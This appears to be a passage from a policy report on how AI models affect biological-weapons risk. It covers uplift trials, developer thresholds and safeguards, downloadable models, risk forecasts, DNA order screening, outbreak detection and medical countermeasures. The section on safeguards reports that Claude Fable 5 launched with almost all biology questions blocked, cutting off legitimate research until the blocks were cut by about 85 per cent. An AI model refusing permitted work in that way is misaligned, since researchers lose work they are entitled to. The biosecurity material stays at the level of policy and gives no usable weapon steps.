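Other results suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group reached the step. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.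 Still, the estimate makes a very large benefit from those models unlikely.

### Why a high score may not help at the bench

Laboratory work has many steps, and AI helps with only some of them. Suppose a project has ten steps and a novice has a 70 per cent chance of getting each one right. The novice's chance of completing the project is about 3 per cent. If AI raises the chance of success to 95 per cent on each of the five steps that depend mostly on knowledge that can be written down, the chance of completing the project rises to 13 per cent. That is more than four times as high, but the novice still fails most of the time, because the other five steps depend on tacit knowledge, which earlier attackers lacked.

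Novices also struggle to judge the answers they get. An expert may recognise a wrong suggestion and ask a better question, while a beginner may spend a week following it. In the Active Site trial, people who used AI more did no better at growing cells, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work to a model. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show good technique.

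The trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants could work on the tasks separately instead of completing one continuous project. The researchers supplied the building, equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention.

*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines how well such evaluations estimate real-world risk. Knowledge tests can greatly overstate the risk because they leave out the hands-on work, while a study of beginners can greatly understate it because it excludes the people most able to use the answers.

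### How much do trained biologists gain?

AI companies have themselves tested whether AI makes biological attack easier, though unevenly. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed Anthropic as the only one of seven developers to have reported a controlled trial with people.

In a later trial, Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons experience to write a complete laboratory plan for recreating a difficult virus. Six had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve had Mythos Preview. Each biologist had 16 hours. Graders checked the plans for 18 errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Plans written with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 of these errors, and those written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3. The Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the internet group, but even its best plan had two of these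 errors. The groups were small, and a successful experiment takes much more than a good plan.

A September 2026 exercise examined whether AI can replace specialised training. Five PhD biologists, two of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an expert in using language models to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. The specialists scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best of the other three biologists beat one of the specialists on every measure. With only five teams, the result is only suggestive, but it fits the reports of Anthropic's biology experts. Their median rating of Mythos 5.1 was 2 out of 4, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert has yet given one of the company's models a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist.

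The newest results suggest larger time savings. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's November tests, in which 27 of 32 participants said they could not have finished their task in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with an earlier model. Both results are opinions about what would have happened without AI, not measurements of a comparison group. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged which ideas were new and which details mattered. Experts are much more likely than novices to catch such mistakes.

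The few known cases of worrying use also involve scientists. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five in which they used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. Much legitimate research could do the same, so these cases do not show that anyone was trying to build a weapon.

### Would a newer model change the trial's result?

The Active Site trial ended in August 2025, and most of the models it used are now several generations old. The virology test gives little sign of what has changed since. Scores for Anthropic's models barely moved between April and September 2026, although the models improved at many other scientific tasks. The trials with biologists are more informative. In those, fatal errors fell from 6.6 to 4.3 between two models released within a few months of each other.

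Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Mistakes with genetic sequences were one obstacle for their participants, and newer biology systems make fewer of them. People are also getting better at using AI, and software that connects a language model to automated laboratory equipment could take over some of the manual work. But better answers would not always fix the problems that made participants fail, such as poor technique. Repeating the trial with current models and more people would be more informative than another knowledge test.

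### What biological design models add

Design models matter most for weapons that do not exist in nature. In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that they had used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Of about 300 designs, 16 produced working viruses. Such viruses might treat infections that resist antibiotics. A virus that infects people would be much harder to design and test, and the main model's developers had left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data.

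Most designs failed even in this relatively simple case, and only laboratory work could show which ones. A novice with a list of 300 sequences is no closer to a weapon. A state laboratory could make and test all 300, so design models probably help governments most.

Language models are also becoming able to do some of the work of specialised biological design tools. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a task that a biotechnology company had set 57 skilled people since 2018. The model had to learn from a small set of measurements how well different RNA sequences worked, then predict results for other sequences and design better ones. Its predictions beat those of at least 90 per cent of the people, and its best designs beat those of at least 75 per cent. In another test, it judged by reasoning alone which altered versions of a harmless virus's shell would assemble properly, and did better than a simple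 use of a specialised protein model. Neither test involved anything dangerous, and Anthropic considers such skill necessary but not sufficient for designing a new weapon. But someone who could not operate a design tool might soon be able to ask a language model to do it.

*Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Lee, 2026) proposes an "if-then" policy, where governments decide in advance what to do if a design tool reaches a specified hazardous capability. This is sensible for a fast-moving technology, because writing a rule can take longer than training the next model. However, it is hard to choose a test that would show a tool had reached the threshold without creating something dangerous.

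### What the developers conclude

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic harm. It crosses the second if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon of this kind. The company is not certain that its strongest models cross the first threshold, but treats them as if they do. It judges that they do not cross the second, and maintained that judgement for Mythos 5.2 in November 2026.

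The second threshold has become harder to reach. In April 2026, a model would have passed it by significantly helping expert-backed teams to make weapons far deadlier than COVID-19. Anthropic acknowledged then that this wording, read literally, might already cover Mythos Preview and many other models, and said it would probably revise the wording. By September, the test was whether a model could substitute for scarce experts. Between those dates, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is close to the April wording. There is a good argument for the change, since a threshold that any competent research assistant would pass is not much use. But a company that rewrites its own threshold as its models approach it needs outside checks. Mowshowitz agrees with the November decision, but wants Anthropic to explain what result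 would have changed it.

OpenAI and Google took similar positions in the summer of 2025. In July, OpenAI began treating ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology as a precaution, though it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. In August, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for such weapons. It is hard to tell which company's models are the most dangerous because the companies use different methods, comparison groups and reporting formats, according to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*.

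All three companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests and monitor how people use them. Anthropic also uses separate AI programs to block hazardous exchanges as they happen, pays outsiders to report weaknesses and guards its models against theft. It sells the same underlying model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while biomedical organisations can apply to use the less restricted Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

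These safeguards also get in the way of legitimate work. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because a harmful project can look like ordinary research. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut the number of blocks by about 85 per cent in August 2026 but still barred riskier work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Vetting users is a better answer than blocking a whole science, although it gives the least restricted models to trained people, who gain the most from them.

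### Models that anyone can download

A company can monitor and block requests to its AI model only on computers it controls. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, other people can run their own copies. The company cannot see what they ask or take the model back. Downloadable models have advantages for research, privacy and users who cannot afford the commercial services, but any safeguard against biological misuse has to be in place before release.

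Downloadable models catch up with closed ones within months. In December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from general test scores that the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best public closed ones. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Neither figure is for biology. If the gap there is similar, a downloadable model as capable in biology as Anthropic's Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, would appear between December 2026 and April 2027.

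Governments and companies would then have only a few months to prepare after learning that a closed model was dangerous. Safeguards outside the model, such as screening DNA orders, do not depend on which model an attacker uses.

### How much could AI raise the risk of an epidemic?

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people.

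| Situation | Yearly risk (median expert) | Risk over ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 3% |
| AI reaches certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 14% |
| The same, with protected closed models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% | 4% |

The experts expected safeguards to remove nearly all of the added risk. Half of those safeguards are already in doubt, because comparable models may soon be available to download.

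The fivefold increase is also less reliable than it looks. Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but o3 had already done so when researchers ran the test in 2025. Forecasters later made the opposite error about the Active Site trial. They expected AI to more than double the success rate in the laboratory, but it made no visible difference. Anyone who based the 1.5 per cent on the assumption that a high test score meant practical help should now lower it.

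GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches a similar figure with a different method. It assumes that AI lets an extra 10 per cent of people with a science or engineering degree make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker then rises from 0.15 to 1 per cent, which adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year. That implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so most of the expected harm comes from rare but very large disasters.

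Sceptics can point out that the Active Site trial found no such improvement, even with a harmless virus and a stocked laboratory, but the trial cannot rule one out. At the top of its confidence interval, AI would multiply the internet group's 6.6 per cent success rate by 2.62, to about 17 per cent, an increase of nearly 11 percentage points. The sceptics have the stronger argument about novices using the models of 2025, but their case is much weaker for trained scientists, because AI mistakes that mislead a beginner may delay an expert by only an afternoon.

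Even if AI helps novices a great deal, the overall danger might rise less than that suggests. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future repeat of the trial found AI made novices five times as successful, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as high. An attacker would still need a motive, materials and enough time to work without being caught.

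## How can a biological attack be prevented or contained?

Investigators may never identify who released a germ, so governments cannot rely on threats of retaliation as much as they do with nuclear weapons. Governments can also make an attack harder to prepare, find an outbreak sooner and slow its spread. No single measure is very reliable, but each reduces the risk left by the others. If prevention stops half of all attempts, and early detection and containment avert 90 per cent of the deaths from the rest, expected deaths fall by 95 per cent.

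### Verification talks

The BWC still has no inspectors, 25 years after the United States rejected a draft inspection system. In 2022 its members set up a working group to try again. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists seven areas in which the group must make recommendations, including verification, scientific advances and help for a country under attack. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that 93.5 per cent of the group's draft was agreed or close to it by late August 2026. States still disagreed about exports. Some wanted easier access to biological materials and technology for peaceful purposes, while others wanted to keep the right to refuse sales that could help a weapons programme.

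The group's last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 and is due to end on 11 December, according to UNODA. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that the draft would create a mechanism to assess scientific advances, and that members are also discussing a path towards stronger verification. Even a fully successful session would not create any inspectors, because the verification text mainly sets out what future talks might cover. The 2027 review conference would still have to adopt the text by consensus, so one country could block it.

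Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Richard Guthrie of CBW Events reports that some individual delegates have wondered whether a different forum might work better. Guthrie considers the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which covers only the use of biological weapons, an obvious choice. Policing only their use would be a narrower goal but probably an easier one, because investigators of a suspected attack have patients and samples to examine.

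In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea "brilliant", but the administration had done nothing more about it by December 2025, according to Fluegel (2025) in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*. The Trench reported in *a very thin gruel indeed* that it could not find an official text of the prepared remarks, so it is unclear whether other parts of the government had approved the proposal.

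AI could search scientific papers, trade records and satellite images for signs of a secret programme. In the earlier example of 5,000 laboratories, inspectors suspected 108, of which only eight were guilty. If AI cut the share of innocent laboratories that come under suspicion from 2 to 0.2 per cent, inspectors would have only about 18 suspects, including the same eight. But AI could not determine whether a fermenter was meant for vaccines or weapons, and developers have only a few known secret programmes to train it on. Fluegel thinks the speech matters more as a sign of American interest in the BWC than as a technical plan.

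### Screening DNA orders

Companies make synthetic DNA to order for laboratories. Screening these orders is meant to stop someone from using the DNA to build a dangerous germ. Software compares each order with the sequences of known germs and toxins, and the company checks the customer's identity and asks about anything suspicious. In 2006 a journalist bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a company that had not checked properly. Large suppliers agreed on common checks, but these remained mostly voluntary for decades, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*.

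On 5 November 2026 the White House made screening of synthetic DNA orders a condition of federal funding for the life sciences. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers with this funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) through a service verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. New benchtop machines must refuse jobs that such a service has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* notes that the previous framework, from 2024, relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they complied. The new policy takes full effect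 in October 2027.

Its main weakness is that it does not cover buyers without federal funding, who carry out an estimated 25 per cent of American research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Suppliers that sell only to private customers have little reason to pay for screening. Two bills in Congress could close this gap, and major American suppliers have endorsed legislation covering the whole market.

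*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) describes other gaps that scientists have found. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that a buyer could divide purchases among suppliers, none of which would see the whole pattern. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the policy leaves out benchtop machines already in use, and that scientists can alter germs without ordering long stretches of DNA. NIST also has much to do in a short time, with no guarantee of enough money.

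British screening guidance from October 2024 covers all suppliers and users in the country, whoever funds them, but is not binding. Under the guidance, suppliers should verify the customer's identity for every order and ask for updated information every 18 months, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. In the European Union, the Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would make screening compulsory. For now, practice differs between member states. France, for example, regulates synthetic DNA from dangerous germs but has not told suppliers how to screen orders, *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* reports. An international standard for screening has existed since 2024, but *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* notes that no country has to adopt it.

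*Closing the implementation gap* describes free, open-source screening software from IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation. Most of the expense of screening is in paying people to review suspicious orders. Wittmann and colleagues (2025) found that screening software needed strengthening against AI-designed proteins, and developers have since improved it.

Screening by only some suppliers protects less than it appears to. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a 2030 target for more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen their orders and customers, and for 90 per cent to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. If the two were independent, a supplier chosen at random would have about a 72 per cent chance of doing both. A buyer who knew which suppliers did not screen could avoid the checks completely, so Monrad and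 colleagues also want to keep potential attackers from learning which companies might let an order through. A law requiring every supplier to screen would be more dependable.

### Finding an outbreak early

Suppose infections double every three days, and doctors would normally recognise an outbreak after 32,000 people had caught the disease. If they recognised it fifteen days, or five doublings, earlier, only 1,000 people would have caught it. Health workers might be able to trace the contacts of 1,000 people, but they would have little hope of doing so for 32,000. Recognising an outbreak fifteen days earlier helps much less if the disease spreads slowly.

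| Infections double every | Growth in 15 days | Growth in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 32 times | About 10 billion times |
| 7 days | 4.4 times | About 20,000 times |
| 15 days | 2 times | About 100 times |
| 30 days | 1.4 times | About 10 times |

*The growth assumes an unlimited supply of people to infect.*

People often shed a virus into the sewers before they feel ill, so sewage can reveal an outbreak early. The cheapest method is to test it for particular germs. In 2022 British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage, and the government offered extra vaccine doses to children aged one to nine, although no one there was known to have been paralysed. These tests miss germs that nobody thought to look for. Metagenomic sequencing reads whatever genetic fragments are in a sample, and software searches them for sequences that are unfamiliar, altered or rapidly becoming more common.

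A new virus is hard to detect in sewage because almost everything there is harmless. Suppose that when 1 per cent of a city's people have caught the virus in the past week, one in every 100 million genetic fragments in the sewage comes from it. Reading a billion fragments, for roughly $1,000, would find about ten from the virus. If only a tenth as many people were infected, finding ten would take ten times as much sequencing. If infections doubled every three days, this extra sequencing would give about ten more days of warning, and another ten days would cost ten times as much again.

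Hospitals can also sequence samples from patients with unexplained illnesses, in which the germ is much easier to find than in sewage. If one infected person in 100 goes to hospital, and hospitals sequence samples from one in ten of those patients, they will sequence about one sample for every 1,000 infections. But if patients arrive ten days after infection, the outbreak will have grown tenfold in that time, to about 10,000 infections. In a city of 5 million people, the sewage programme in the example would need 50,000 recent infections to find ten fragments. Hospitals would therefore find this disease first, but sewage testing would be better at finding a virus that made only one infected person in 10,000 seriously ill.

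Neither method helps much with a non-contagious disease like anthrax. Victims need antibiotics within days, so detectors have to find the germ in the air. The American BioWatch programme, begun in 2003, put air samplers in more than 30 cities at a cost of about $80 million a year. Staff had to collect the filters and take them to a laboratory, so a warning could take up to 36 hours.

A warning is also useless if nobody acts on it. A Chinese company had sequenced most of the COVID-19 virus by late December 2019, but the Chinese government did not confirm that it was spreading between people until 20 January. An outbreak that doubles every three days grows 256-fold during a 24-day delay. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls the American system "structurally incapable of detecting and responding to certain classes of threats".

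### Masks and cleaner air

Masks and air cleaning work against almost any airborne germ, even before anyone has identified it. An N95 mask filters out at least 95 per cent of test particles, though a poor fit makes it less effective. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and a mask blocks 80 per cent of transmission, whether the infected person or the person exposed wears it. If people wear masks for 40 per cent of their contacts, masks on infected people cut transmission by 32 per cent, and masks on the people exposed cut what remains by another 32 per cent. Each infected person then infects 3 × 0.68², or about 1.4 others, and the epidemic still grows. If people wear masks for 60 per cent of their contacts, each infected person infects about 0.8 others and the epidemic shrinks.

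Cleaning indoor air could prevent enough of the remaining infections to make an outbreak shrink. The concentration of particles in a room is inversely proportional to how fast ventilation, filters and settling remove them. If these now clear the equivalent of three roomfuls of air an hour, adding filters that clean another six will cut the concentration to a third. If this prevented a third of the remaining infections in the first case, each person would infect about 0.9 others instead of 1.4. A portable filter for a classroom costs a few hundred dollars. Lamps that emit far-ultraviolet light, which inactivates germs but hardly penetrates skin, may eventually clean the air quietly, though researchers are still studying their long-term safety and the ozone they produce.

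Masks work only if people have them and are willing to wear them. In early 2020 the US national stockpile had about 12 million usable N95 masks, while officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion in a year. Reusable masks for 50 million essential workers would cost about $2 billion at $40 each, and workers could use them for months by replacing the filters. Cleaning indoor air depends less on people's behaviour, and it also reduces ordinary colds and influenza. But it does little to protect people talking face to face, and equipping millions of buildings would take years.

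### Vaccines and stockpiles

Britain authorised the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine in December 2020, almost 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, wants to cut that interval to 100 days and asked donors for $3.5 billion to support its work from 2022 to 2026. One way to save time is to develop and test prototype vaccines for each family of viruses in advance, then adapt the closest one when a new virus appears.

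Even a vaccine that arrives in 100 days is too late if nothing slows the disease. If infections doubled every three days, a single infection could in theory grow to more than the world's population in that time. If masks, clean air and fewer contacts slowed the doubling to every 15 days, 1,000 infections would grow to about 100,000. Vaccines also depend on political support. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled about $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the kind that companies can adapt fastest.

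Stockpiled vaccines and drugs can be used sooner than new ones, which must first be developed. The United States has enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population and large supplies of antibiotics for anthrax. But medicines expire, and an attacker could choose a germ for which there is no stockpile.

Poor countries may have to wait much longer for vaccines, which gives them less reason to share samples quickly. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, but in September 2026 they were still negotiating how to share germs and the resulting medicines, according to WHO's *Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing* (2026).

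### Where AI helps the defender

AI is probably most useful to defenders for detecting biological threats. It can help screening software judge what an unfamiliar protein might do, even if its sequence resembles nothing on a list of known threats. It can also search billions of genetic fragments from sewage, too many for human analysts to examine, for signs of genetic engineering. In both cases people can check the result before acting.

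AI may speed up vaccine development less than people expect. The American company Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in about two days, and testing and manufacturing took most of the year. AI could still save months when a virus is unfamiliar and nobody knows the best target. Before an outbreak, it could also help scientists find drugs that work against whole families of viruses. Unlike attackers, defenders can work openly, share data and run large trials. But an attacker may need only one successful design, while defenders may have to make and deliver billions of doses.

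### Would a good defence discourage attackers?

Deterrence by denial means discouraging an attack by making it unlikely to achieve its purpose. Suppose success is worth G to the attacker, and an attempt means a loss of C in money, effort and risk of arrest. The attack is worthwhile only if its chance of success is greater than C/G. If C is a tenth of G, the threshold is 10 per cent. A defence that cut the chance of success from 40 to 5 per cent would then make the attack no longer worthwhile, even if nobody could prove who was responsible.

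This reasoning is most convincing for a government that wants to weaken an enemy's army, because vaccinated troops with good masks are a poor target. But the attacker has to know about the defence and believe it works. A low chance of success did not stop Aum Shinrikyo, which kept trying biological weapons after repeated failures.

Denial works badly against someone who wants only disruption. The anthrax letters of 2001 closed a US Senate office building for three months and a Washington mail centre for more than two years. Cleaning the contaminated buildings cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Better medicine might have saved the five people who died but prevented little of this disruption. Sensitive detectors could add to the disruption if officials closed a station or an airport whenever they found a harmless trace.

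*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader approach that includes the ability to keep society and industry working after an attack. This deals with disruption more directly, since an attacker would gain much less if a city could test, clean and reopen a building in three days instead of three months. Faster recovery would not deter everyone, because even one death could cause the fear and publicity that some attackers want. Against those attackers, police work and control of dangerous germs in laboratories matter more than vaccines.
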